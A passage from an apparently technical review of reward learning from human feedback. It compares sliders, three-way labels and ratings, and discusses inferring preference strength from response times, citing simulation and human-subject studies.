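One kind of soft label, made from exact rewards, probably helped on several robot tasks. These labels didn't contain the strength of preferences, so the results don't show that including it helps.

### A slider in a simulated car

Wilde and colleagues ran a better test in 2021. In their model, the reading of an error-free user is $\psi$, the reward gap between two paths divided by the gap at which the slider reaches its end. A real user places the slider less precisely, so the model adds random noise $\nu$ and rounds the result to the nearest position:

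$$\mu=\text{round}(\psi+\nu,\ \epsilon),\qquad \nu\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the distance between neighbouring positions, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error. A slider with $\epsilon=1$ has only the positions −1, 0 and 1, which makes it a three-way label. The same model can therefore simulate both formats with the same noise.

Suppose the true reading is 0.3 and the noise is 0.1. A slider with steps of 0.1 then gives 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 87% of the time. The three-way version gives "equal" 98% of the time, because the noisy reading must pass 0.5 to round to a strict preference.

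The simulated task was to learn how someone wants a car to drive. The reward was a weighted sum of ten features, such as speed, smoothness and distance from another car. Wilde and colleagues drew 71 sets of weights at random and combined each with four saturation levels, which gave 284 simulated users for each method. Each user answered 20 questions with a noise of 0.1. The learner chose the pairs of paths to show by information gain, by maximum regret or at random. Maximum regret means showing the best paths for two plausible users, where each user's best path would be a poor choice for the other user.

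When the learner used information gain, the match between estimated and true weights rose from 0.77 with three-way labels to 0.86 with the slider, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the figures in the paper's main text. Its table of results gives somewhat different values, from 0.79 to 0.90, and also shows the progress after 10 questions:

| How the learner chose pairs | Three-way, 10 questions | Three-way, 20 questions | Slider, 10 questions | Slider, 20 questions |
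|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Maximum regret | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| At random | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

In every row, ten slider answers did slightly better than twenty three-way answers. The clearest estimate from simulation is therefore that leaving out the strength of a preference about doubles the number of questions needed. Choosing the pairs well helped roughly as much as recording strength. Three-way labels on pairs chosen by information gain matched the true weights slightly better than slider answers on random pairs.

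The effect on the car's behaviour was much smaller. Wilde and colleagues took the path that was best under the estimated weights and divided its true reward by that of the best available path. With information gain, this ratio rose from 0.97 to 1. The three-way labels left the weights noticeably wrong, but usually not wrong enough to make the car choose a much worse path. That difference could still matter in a task where mistakes are serious.

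The comparison was somewhat unfair to three-way labels. In the simulation, users answered "equal" whenever the noisy reading was between −0.5 and 0.5. For a user whose slider reaches its end only at the largest possible gap, a difference of 40% of that maximum would be labeled "equal" 84% of the time, though few people would call such paths about equal. A narrower band would have given more "left" or "right" answers. However, the learner's model included the width of the band, so it did not treat "equal" answers as exact ties. The researchers also found that two-way choices did slightly worse than three-way labels. They note that three-way labels did better in this model than in earlier work on a simpler driving task, but this is only partly reassuring because they had changed the noise model as well as the rule for ties.

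The amount of noise matters more. If true readings are spread evenly along the slider, one slider answer carries about 2.3 bits of information about the true reading at a noise of 0.1, and a three-way answer carries about 1.2. At a noise of 0.35, the value that best fitted three pilot users before the studies with people, the figures fall to about 0.9 and 0.7. The slider answer goes from carrying nearly twice as much information as the three-way answer to about a third more, because most of the slider's extra positions now record noise.

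Wilde and colleagues repeated the simulation with a noise of 0.3 and 160 users per method. All the methods did worse, but the slider still did best on both the weights and the reward. The slider hardly improved predictions of how users would answer new questions. Its lead was also smaller in an easier driving task with four features instead of ten.

We should expect the slider to have some advantage, because exact slider readings can never leave more reward functions open than choices do. The simulation estimates the size of that advantage, but only for users who behave exactly as the learner assumes. Their rewards are weighted sums of the ten features, their readings are proportional to the gap, and their errors have the assumed size and average zero.

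### Ratings and comparisons since 2025

More recent experiments mostly compare pairwise judgements with ratings, in which the teacher scores one segment at a time on a scale with a limited number of steps. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including six robot tasks and three driving tasks. The six kinds were ratings, pairwise judgements, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and judgements of which of two such groups was better.

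For the ratings, the teacher divided the range of segment returns into ten intervals of equal width and gave each segment a score from 1 to 10. It derived the comparisons from the same returns but dropped pairs whose returns differed by less than 10% of the standard deviation. The paper's definition of a comparison allows "equal", but dropping these pairs left only strict preferences in the experiment. The researchers trained reward models on datasets of 10,000 segments or groups, then trained agents on each model.

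Other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons across the environments. Judgements about groups of situations generally did best, although demonstrations did best on Swimmer. Ratings, which the researchers fitted by squared error, were also competitive. The same loss had done badly on robot tasks in 2017 because the targets varied widely, but a scale from 1 to 10 removes that variation. Another important difference is that Metz and colleagues collected all their segments in advance from agents at many stages of training, whereas the 2017 reward model had to be updated as the agent changed.

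Their results give a further reason not to expect much from preference strength alone. A reward model that correlated well with the true reward did not reliably produce a good agent. On Ant, the correlation was high but the agent did poorly, while on Humanoid some agents came close to expert level even though the correlation was weak. Recovering the sizes of preferences more accurately should therefore improve the correlation, but may not improve behaviour. In small control experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues, which took preference strength from simulated returns, the differences from ordinary training were often within the margin of error.

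In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) found a much larger advantage for ratings. Their method, R4, draws one segment from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If segments with ratings of 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3\approx0.67$. R4 smooths the ranking slightly so that the network can learn from it.

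The experiments compared R4 with three methods that learn from comparisons, including PEBBLE, and with RbRL, an earlier method that learns from ratings. RbRL assigns each rating an interval of returns and pulls predictions towards the middle of that interval. The table gives the average final return over five runs.

| Task | R4 (ratings) | RbRL (ratings) | Best of the three comparison methods |
|---|---|---|---|
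| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 beat the best comparison method on every task, although its learning curve as a whole was not significantly better on the walking task for Walker. But RbRL, which also used ratings, did worse than the best comparison method on four of the six tasks, so the training method evidently mattered at least as much as the kind of label. A cleaner test on fixed datasets, which kept the ratings the same and changed only the loss, also suggests that the training method matters. Agents on Half Cheetah reached an average return of 3,638 with R4 and 1,746 with RbRL, though with five runs the difference in final return fell just short of statistical significance.

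R4 uses only the order of the ratings, so its lead is not evidence for the value of preference strength. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings and exact ranks, its loss is lowest for precisely those reward functions that put the classes in the right order. A reward function that places "good" barely above "neutral" therefore fits as well as one that places it far above.

Ratings can nevertheless order many more pairs of segments than the same number of comparisons. If a teacher rates 100 segments and puts ten in each of ten classes, the ratings determine the order of 4,500 pairs. A hundred comparisons settle 100 pairs directly, plus any that follow from them. Ratings also show whether two equally rated segments are both good or both poor, which a tie does not.

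The design of the experiment favoured R4 in some respects. The simulated teacher used many narrow classes for poor segments early in training and merged them as the agent improved. On the Walker walking task, it began with 16 classes and ended with ten. The researchers used the true reward to set the class boundaries, so the teacher made its finest distinctions where an agent early in training needed them. R4 also chose segments in its own way and asked for more labels early on, while the other methods kept their usual settings. Kharyal and colleagues tried these changes on the other methods, which did no better or did worse. R4 did about as well without them in two of three tasks.

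The budget, by contrast, favored the methods that used comparisons. A rating and a comparison each counted as one label, so these methods got feedback on twice as many segments. A person would need more time to watch those segments, so giving every method the same viewing time would have increased R4's lead.

Different kinds of feedback also leave different parts of the reward uncertain. In a simulated grid world, *MAVRL* (2026) found that ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but the fitted reward could be too high on squares that the agent often passed through. A reward model trained on ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and stop signals came close to the true reward everywhere. This suggests that ratings could be useful alongside three-way labels, although a grid world is far simpler than the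 tasks for which people have to supply the reward.

### What a simulated teacher cannot show

All these teachers take the strength of a preference from the same reward function that the researchers later use to score the agent. A person has no such function and must turn an impression into a number, which they may do differently from one pair to the next.

Researchers do add errors, but usually of a convenient kind that falls mostly on close pairs. Metz and colleagues did this by adding random noise to the returns before deriving the comparisons. They acknowledge that this may underestimate human error, because people also press the wrong key or misunderstand a clip. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) draws the same distinction between two of the teachers from B-Pref. The Bradley-Terry teacher errs mostly on close pairs, whereas the one that reverses a fixed share of its answers also gets easy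 pairs wrong, producing labels that no reward function can explain.

Graded labels can also be wrong in strength even when every answer favors the correct option. In the example with gems and coins, slider readings of 0.2 and −0.4 gave the exact direction of the weights, 36.9 degrees. If the user becomes more emphatic after the first pair and enters −0.8 for the second, the learner estimates 39.8 degrees. That is still a good estimate, and closer to the truth than some of the directions that the plain choices allow. But a learner that treats the readings as exact has now ruled out the true weights, which correct choices can never do. A learner that allows for noise would avoid this, but would give each reading less weight. None of the simulated teachers above changed its scale between answers in this way.

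People's ratings look different from simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate clips of two simulated robots and let them choose their own scales. The participants used between 4 and 12 classes and often gave different ratings to segments with similar true returns, which a simulated teacher would have rated alike. Agents trained with R4 on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. This is encouraging for using people's ratings to rank segments, but R4 ignores the distances between classes, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can report how much better one segment is than another.

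## How people use three options and graded scales

Only studies with people can show how well people report the strength of their preferences. Wilde and colleagues ran two such studies, comparing their slider with three-way labels.

### A slider and three options for the same robot

Participants taught a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base, to serve a drink. Each question showed them videos of two ways of doing the task, taken from a set of 120. The videos could differ in the drink, the robot's speed, the height of its path, the orientation of a pan, and whether the drink passed over the pan or behind it. Participants answered either on a slider with 21 positions or by choosing left, right or "about equal".

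In the first study, 18 people answered ten three-way questions and ten slider questions about random pairs, and ten more slider questions about pairs chosen by information gain. In the second, 14 people answered ten questions in each format, all chosen by information gain. After each set of ten, participants watched the path that scored highest under the reward function learned from their answers, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. They also answered ten more slider questions about random pairs, which the researchers held back for testing.

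The test measured log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the learned model gave to the held-back answers. Values closer to zero are better.

| Study | How the learner chose pairs | Answer format | Log-likelihood of held-back answers | Rating of the robot's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At random | Three-way | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 1 | At random | Slider | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | Information gain | Slider | −29.7 | 4.2 |
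| 2 | Information gain | Three-way | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | Information gain | Slider | −28.8 | 4.5 |

Slider answers led to better predictions in both studies (p < 0.001). If the figures are natural logarithms, the slider model gave held-back answers, on average, about 4.5 times the probability that the three-way model did when pairs were random, and 5.6 times when pairs were chosen by information gain.

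These factors probably overstate the value of knowing preference strength. A model that gave all 21 positions the same probability would score $10\ln(1/21)$, or about −30. The best slider models scored barely higher than that, and the three-way models scored far lower. Lack of information alone should not make a model score worse than an even guess, so the three-way models must have given high probability to the wrong positions.

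The way the learner interpreted "left" may explain this. In the simulations, it treated "left" as a noisy slider reading above 0.5. If it did the same here, then when someone pressed "left" for a slight preference, it would have predicted stronger slider readings than the held-back answers showed. Part of the gap would then come from a wrong assumption about when people call two paths equal.

The test also consisted entirely of slider answers, which could favour a model trained on them. Wilde and colleagues argue that a good model should predict any kind of answer, but they accept that people may have habits in using a slider that only slider data would capture. They therefore reanalysed the first study, training on the first seven answers in each set and testing on three slider answers and three three-way answers. Both slider models still beat the three-way model (p < 0.05). This is only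 partly reassuring, because the three slider answers alone could account for the combined result.

Better predictions did not clearly lead to better behaviour. Participants rated the path learned from three-way labels slightly higher in the first study and the path learned from the slider slightly higher in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, although with so few people the studies could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 points. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten answers in either format were enough to find a path people liked, since average ratings were around 4 out of 5. They also suggest that the slider mainly helps to predict preferences between paths that are not the best. This fits their simulations, in which three-way labels left the weights noticeably wrong but the chosen path nearly right. The choice of pairs seems to have affected participants'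 ratings more than the answer format did. With slider answers, the average rating rose from 3.6 for random pairs to 4.2 for pairs chosen by information gain (p ≈ 0.05).

People found the three-way questions easier, rating them 4.5 out of 5 for ease in the first study and 4.6 in the second, compared with 3.8 and 3.6 for the slider (p < 0.01). Surprisingly, they did not find the slider more expressive: it scored 3.8 against 4.1 for the three-way format in the first study, and both scored 4.3 in the second. Wilde and colleagues consider the slider's loss of ease minor compared with the gain in learning. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict people's preferences, but less so if it is to find one good path. Wilde and colleagues also gave each format the same number of questions rather than the same amount of time, so if people took longer with the slider, its advantage would be smaller.

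### How precisely people place a slider

Before the studies, Wilde and colleagues asked three pilot users 30 questions each, then tried noise levels from 0.05 to 1 to see which best predicted their slider answers. The best value was 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the main simulations. This is a large error on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0.35, someone whose true reading is 0.3 would place the slider on the wrong side 16% of the time and within one step of 0.3 only 33% of the time, compared with 87% at 0.1.

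The noise setting has to account for everything the model gets wrong, including features people care about but the learner doesn't know of, and preferences that are not simple weighted sums. The high value therefore doesn't mean that people's hands or judgements are that unsteady. Wilde and colleagues suspect the high value means their model of how people use the slider is inaccurate. Whatever the cause, the learner has to give each reading less weight than it did in the main simulations.

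The procedure probably also made participants more consistent than ordinary labellers. To encourage consistency, the researchers had them fill in a form about what they wanted for each of the five factors before they answered. A labeller without such a list has to work out what matters while answering.

### Questions that people find easy

A three-way question can be hard too, if the clips are nearly the same. Bıyık and colleagues studied this by comparing two methods of choosing pairs, volume removal and information gain. Volume removal, an established method, selects pairs for which both answers are equally likely under the learner's model. They proved that two identical clips meet this criterion perfectly, whereas such a pair has no value under information gain.

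Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each of two methods. The questions came in random order, and participants didn't know which method had chosen each one. After every question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice had been and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

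People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they could not tell the options apart, and the difference was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005). For these two simulated tasks, they then compared the best behaviour under each learned reward function and preferred the one learned from the easier questions (p < 0.05). In this case the easier questions also gave the learner more information, so making labelling easier does not necessarily make the labels less informative.

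These participants had no "about equal" option, so they had to pick a clip even when they could not tell the two apart. Bıyık and colleagues tested the option only with simulated users, who called two clips equal according to the Rao-Kupper model. Adding it reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. They then reran the simulations and discarded every "about equal" answer, to check whether the benefit came only from avoiding wrong answers. Learning slowed in three of the four tasks, so the "about equal" answers were themselves informative. The option still helped when the learner did not know the user's indifference threshold, which varied between 0 and 2.

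Wilde and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that their participants found three-way questions easier than the slider partly because they could answer "about equal". This is plausible, but the earlier work has no evidence for it from people, and neither group compared a forced choice with a three-way choice with human participants.

Comparisons can be hard even without a scale. In an experiment in Bıyık's dissertation, 15 people trained a robot in two ways. One used five demonstrations by remote control, and the other used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People preferred the system with comparisons and thought its robot did the task better. Many had struggled with the remote control, but they did not rate the comparison system as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each new question, and one found it "tricky" to work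 out what the comparison questions meant. The system chose the pairs by volume removal, so better questions might have helped.

### Do people use a scale consistently?

The case against asking for strength is that people's use of a scale changes over time. A labeller who scores a clip 0.6 in the first minute may score the same behaviour 0.2 in the tenth, after seeing the agent do better. A comparison is less prone to this because the labeller judges both clips together.

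Ji and Chen (2025) examined this in *Pref-GUIDE*, using data from GUIDE, an earlier project in which 50 people watched agents learn to play three visual games and scored them continuously between −1 and 1. Each person scored a bowling game for five minutes, and a treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek for ten minutes each. Each score applied to a segment of three frames and the agent's actions.

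To check the scores for consistency, Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to place similar segments close together on a map, then coloured each segment by its score. If people had scored similar behaviour alike, the colours would have formed patches. For most evaluators, the colours did not, although the mismatch was less obvious in bowling. One evaluator also gave very different scores to near-identical behaviour in segments at least 100 time steps apart. The researchers think people's standards shifted, for example because evaluators rewarded an agent for exploring at first and later expected it to head for the treasure.

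Some of this variation may be reasonable. An evaluator might fairly give a lower score to an agent that has stood in a corner for nine minutes than to one that has stood there for one, because it has made no progress. But a three-frame segment doesn't show how long the agent has been there, so the reward model receives different targets for almost the same input, with nothing in the input to show which is correct.

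Ji and Chen solved this by converting the scores into three-way labels. They took every group of ten consecutive scores, which covers about five seconds, and compared all 45 pairs within it. If two scores differed by less than 5% of the range, the pair became a tie with a target of 0.5. Otherwise, the segment with the higher score won. Suppose three segments in a group have scores of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.70, and the evaluator's scores span the full range from −1 to 1. The first two differ by 0.04, less than the limit of 0.1, so they tie, and the third beats both. The labels omit the winning margin of about 0.4, but they are also unaffected if the evaluator becomes stricter a few minutes later.

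The researchers then let the agents train without further human feedback, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. With data from the 15 evaluators who did best on cognitive tests, the three-way labels produced better agents in all three games than GUIDE, which had fitted a reward model to the scores themselves. With data from all 50 evaluators, the agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure hunt, so converting the scores did not make up for poor feedback. The best results came from a version in which the 50 reward models voted on each pair and the share of votes became a soft label. In the treasure hunt and hide and seek, its agents did better than agents trained on a reward function designed by experts.

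Performance dropped when Ji and Chen compared scores from across the whole session instead of only those within five seconds of each other, which supports their explanation that people's scoring standards drift. It also dropped when they removed the band for ties, which suggests that very small differences in score were mostly noise. They did not test whether the larger differences within a five-second group were informative. The conversion also turned each score into many training pairs, which may account for some of the gain. The results are good evidence against treating live scores as fixed targets, but weaker evidence against graded comparisons, in which people see both clips together.

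Graded comparisons can also be inconsistent. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people did not prefer the same response again in about a third of the pairs. Some of these answers may have moved only to "about the same", which the researchers also counted as a change. They considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use, so they trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, which made up 291 of the 673 strict preferences. They did not check whether people who had answered "much better" gave the same strength again.

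Different people also use the same scale differently. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked 94 people to rate pairs of chatbot responses from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the numbers, and then to choose A, B or a tie. Half read the responses and half heard a synthetic voice speak them. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that came from the responses rather than the raters or chance. For a single rater, reliability was only 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. Averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.74 and 0.81.

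Each person may be consistent even when agreement is low, because people can hold steady but different views of what makes a good response. But low agreement makes one person's graded label a poor guide to how others would answer. Three-way labels from single raters have the same problem. Broukhim and colleagues also calculated agreement for three-way labels, but they recorded the choices by order of presentation, which varied between participants, so the figures do not show which format is more reliable.

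*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a more basic difficulty, which psychologists have known about since the 1970s. People sometimes choose A over B when asked to pick one, but give B the higher number when asked to rate them. If this happens with robot clips, a rating can't be treated as a more detailed choice, because the two methods can disagree about which clip is better. The same paper reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency therefore affects yes-or-no conclusions too, and switching to three options would not remove it.

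Graded answers can still be useful despite these problems. The slider in the robot study was noisy but still improved predictions, and a learner can allow for noise given a rough estimate of its size. Drift is more harmful than random error, because averaging more answers from the same period does not cancel it.

### What a stated strength measures

A participant in the robot study who moves the slider 60% of the way towards the left path may mean that the left path is moderately better, or that it is probably better but they are not sure. They may also be answering more firmly because the difference is easy to see.

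How the learner should use the number depends on which of these meanings it has. If it measures size, the reward gap should be about 60% of the gap at which this person would push the slider to the end. If it measures confidence, the learner should treat it as a probability, like a soft label of 0.8. If it mostly reflects how visible the difference is, the learner cannot work out the gap, for the same reason it cannot do so from error rates.

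The drink task could easily mix these up. Anyone can see that the robot brought milk instead of orange juice, but it is harder to judge from two videos which arm moved faster. A person who cares equally about the drink and the speed might therefore give a firmer answer about the drink. The interface had a button that restarted both videos together, which would make speeds easier to compare. A change to the video player could thus in principle change the stated strength without changing anyone's preference.

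Broukhim and colleagues found differences of this kind in how people used their rating scale. When participants preferred one of two written responses, their ratings differed by 41.7 points on average. For the same words spoken aloud, the average was 27.9 points. When participants declared a tie, the ratings differed by only 3 to 4 points, whether the responses were written or spoken. A gap of 30 points is smaller than average for a preference between texts but larger than average for one between recordings, so any rule that converts rating gaps into reward gaps would have to treat text and speech separately.

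In a follow-up with 45 participants, the researchers also played the earlier part of the conversation aloud. Giving each speaker a different voice widened the average rating gap by about 13 points compared with using one voice for both (p = 0.015). Distinct voices may have made the responses easier to tell apart, or they may have made the differences matter more to listeners, but we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

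Researchers can test whether a mild slider reading means a small preference or an uncertain one by showing the same pair again. If the preference is small but certain, the person should choose the same side almost every time. In the retest of chatbot responses, only 59% of "slightly better" answers stayed on the same side, which suggests that these answers reflect a good deal of doubt as well as size. Researchers could also ask about size and confidence separately, or point out the difference between two clips and see whether the reading changes. Asking what an improvement is worth in money, as Whitfill and Slocum did, is more clearly a question about size and gives everyone the same unit, but such questions take longer to answer.

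### How instructions and training change the labels

Even the direction of a preference depends on what labellers think they are being asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed this in a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose that in one clip it takes three steps away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1, and in another it takes three steps towards the goal and collects none, for a total of −3. The first clip has the higher total, but it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal, so the second shows better decisions. Two people who value everything in the game identically can give opposite labels if one judges the total and the other judges regret, which is how far the decisions fall short of the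 best possible ones.

The researchers taught all participants the rules and rewards, then tried several ways of steering them towards one of these standards. They excluded all "can't tell" answers. In one experiment, they showed 39 people each clip's total reward and 43 others its regret, without telling them to use these figures. Both groups' labels followed the displayed standard more closely than those of 42 people who saw no figures (p < 0.01). Labellers in practice could not see such figures, because computing them requires the reward function that researchers are trying to learn.

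Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also brought their labels closer to that quantity, with ten people per group (p < 0.01 for each). But closer agreement did not always produce better agents. Labels from people trained to judge regret led to good behaviour more often. Training people to judge totals led to comparatively poor behaviour, which the researchers attribute to totals sometimes leaving the reward function ambiguous.

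The researchers trained people in the delivery game and then asked them about a different game. Training on totals carried over, but training on regret did not. Participants in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that learning a demanding calculation and then a new game tired them out. Untrained participants already followed regret fairly closely, which also left less room for improvement.

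Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved labels towards total reward (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random events, a question intended to encourage a third standard, the vehicle's prospects after the clip, significantly moved people towards regret instead. It is evidently hard to predict how people will understand a new wording.

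The answer options can similarly affect how people respond. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that survey researchers have found adding "I don't know" to a question dramatically changes the distribution of answers. Offering "can't tell" may therefore change more about a preference dataset than the number of discarded pairs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not ask people how strong their preferences were, but their results are relevant to graded scales. A slider is as ambiguous about what to judge as a three-way question, and it also leaves unclear what counts as a strong preference. But if people can learn to apply a standard to the direction of a preference, they may also be able to learn a shared scale from worked examples and practice with feedback. The failed transfer for regret suggests that such training should be simple and close to the actual task. Kaufmann and colleagues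 call strength "hard to measure reliably" and avoid asking for it. They try to infer it from indirect signs such as response times.

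## Inferring strength from response times, agreement and rankings

Some researchers avoid the problems of graded scales by asking labellers only which option they prefer. They then infer the strength of each preference from how long the labeller took to answer, whether other labellers agreed, or how answers to different pairs combine into a ranking.

### Why quick answers suggest strong preferences

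Psychologists often explain the speed of choices with the drift-diffusion model, which dates back to Roger Ratcliff's work in 1978. In this model, a person comparing two clips gathers noisy evidence over time. On average, the evidence favours the better clip, and more strongly when the reward gap is large. The person answers once the running total reaches one of two fixed levels, or barriers, one for each clip. When the gap is small, the total moves towards the correct barrier less steadily, so the answer takes longer and is more often wrong.

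Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used a simple version of this model to learn from choices and times together. The evidence starts at zero, drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap $d$, and stops at $a$ or $-a$. The chance of "left" and the average decision time are then

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{a}{d}\tanh(ad).$$

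The first formula is Bradley-Terry, and a barrier of $a=\tfrac12$ gives the version in earlier sections. In the second, $\tanh(ad)$ levels off at 1, so for large gaps the time is inversely proportional to the gap. As the gap grows from 4 to 8, the chance of "left" rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but the average decision time roughly halves.

The table assumes that a choice between two equally good clips takes four seconds on average. Its last two columns come from the Fisher information, which for a timed answer equals the average decision time in the model's units.

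| True gap | Chance of "left" | Average decision time | Answers for a standard error of 0.2, choices only | The same, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 s | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 s | about 240 | about 130 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.9 s | about 1,400 | about 210 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.3 s | about 10,000 | about 300 |

Response times therefore add nothing when the clips are equally good, but they add a great deal when one is much better and labellers make too few mistakes for the learner to gauge the strength of preference from their choices. These figures assume that the model is correct and that the learner knows the barrier.

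A simple way to estimate the gap is to divide the average choice by the average response time. If $c$ is 1 for "left" and −1 for "right", then $d/a=\mathbb{E}[c]/\mathbb{E}[t]$. If someone answers "left" ten times out of ten, the choices alone give an infinite estimate. But if the ten decisions took 20 seconds in total, the ratio is 0.5, and if they took 10 seconds it is 1, so the second gap is twice the first. The unknown barrier scales all of one person's gaps by the same factor, which does no harm. Li and colleagues calculate this ratio for each pair and fit the reward weights to the ratios by linear regression.

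They tested the method on finding a person's favourite option within a limited total answering time. They fitted the model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated that participant's answers to new questions. The learner that used response times picked the wrong option less often than one that used only choices. It also beat a choice-only learner that concentrated on close pairs, partly because people take longer over close pairs, which uses up the available time. The method needs the decision time alone, excluding the time spent taking in the question, but using the whole response time made little difference.

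These results are encouraging, but the simulated participants followed the same model that the learner assumed. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) later gave a loss that tolerates errors in the estimated response times, and proved that, for linear rewards, its advantage over learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proved that a model cannot always adapt to a new person's rewards from a handful of that person's choices, but that it can if it is also given the response times. Both proofs also assume that people follow the learner's model of how response time relates to the gap, so the results apply in practice only to the extent that this model is accurate.

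### What else makes an answer slow

A cautious person sets a higher barrier, so they need more evidence before answering. In the formula, doubling the barrier quadruples the average time for two equally good clips. One person's slow answer may therefore reflect a stronger preference than another person's quick one. Fatigue, boredom and distraction also affect response times, and Li and colleagues warn that crowdsourced workers may not pay steady attention.

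A harder problem is that the drift, like the error rate, depends on how visible a difference is as well as how much it matters. Kaufmann and colleagues write the drift as $\beta d$, where $\beta$ is the person's sensitivity. Response times measure this product more precisely than choices do but do not separate its two factors.

### ResponseRank: using the order of the times

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to depend less on the exact relationship between time and strength. It assumes only that, among comparable answers, quicker ones tend to reflect larger gaps. It first groups comparable answers, such as all those from one labeller. It then writes each pair with the winner first and sorts the group from the quickest answer to the slowest. It adds an anchor, an imaginary pair whose gap is fixed at zero, at the bottom of the list. Finally, it trains the reward model so that the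 pairs' gaps follow that order, from largest to smallest.

The last step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to ranked lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the top item from the whole list, then the next from whatever remains. Here the items in the list are whole comparisons, and their scores are the fitted gaps between winner and loser. For three answers with gaps $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, from quickest to slowest, the probability of the observed order is

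$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1}+e^{g_2}+e^{g_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2}+e^{g_3}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{g_3}}{e^{g_3}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator comes from the anchor, since $e^0=1$. Suppose a BeamRider contractor answers three pairs after 1.5, 2.5 and 5 seconds, and the current reward model gives them gaps of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. The three factors are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.55, so the observed order has a probability of about 7.6%. Training raises this probability. The table compares the gradients with those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. A negative gradient widens the winner's lead.

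| Time | Current gap | Bradley-Terry gradient | ResponseRank gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.5 | −0.38 | −0.75 |
| 2.5 s | 1.0 | −0.27 | −0.04 |
| 5 s | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.02 |

Bradley-Terry's gradient is largest for the slowest answer, because the model gives that answer the lowest probability. ResponseRank's gradient falls almost entirely on the quickest answer, whose reward gap should be the largest but is not. The gradients would be the same if the slowest answer had taken 50 seconds because the contractor took a break.

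Without the anchor, gaps of −1, −2 and −3 would fit the order as well as 3, 2 and 1, although the model would then prefer the loser in every pair. Because of the anchor, a group with a single answer still has one factor, $e^{g}/(e^{g}+1)$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that the winner wins. Each answer without a recorded time can therefore form its own group and train the model in the usual way.

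The order of the gaps between outcomes carries less information than their sizes, but it can be enough to make a decision. The gap between the middle and bottom outcomes is the larger one if three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the smaller one if they are worth 10, 1 and 0. Knowing which gap is larger tells an agent whether the middle outcome is above or below the halfway point, which is all it needs to choose between getting that outcome for certain and taking an even gamble between the top and the bottom. A gamble with other odds would require more comparisons of gaps. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that, with a rich enough set of outcomes, the order of all the gaps determines the rewards up to their scale and zero point.

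### How well it learns the gaps

To measure success, Kaufmann and colleagues used the same correlation between true and fitted gaps as in their test of ordinary reward models. They call it the Pearson distance correlation:

$$\rho=\text{Corr}\big(|u(x)-u(x')|,\ |\hat u(x)-\hat u(x')|\big),$$

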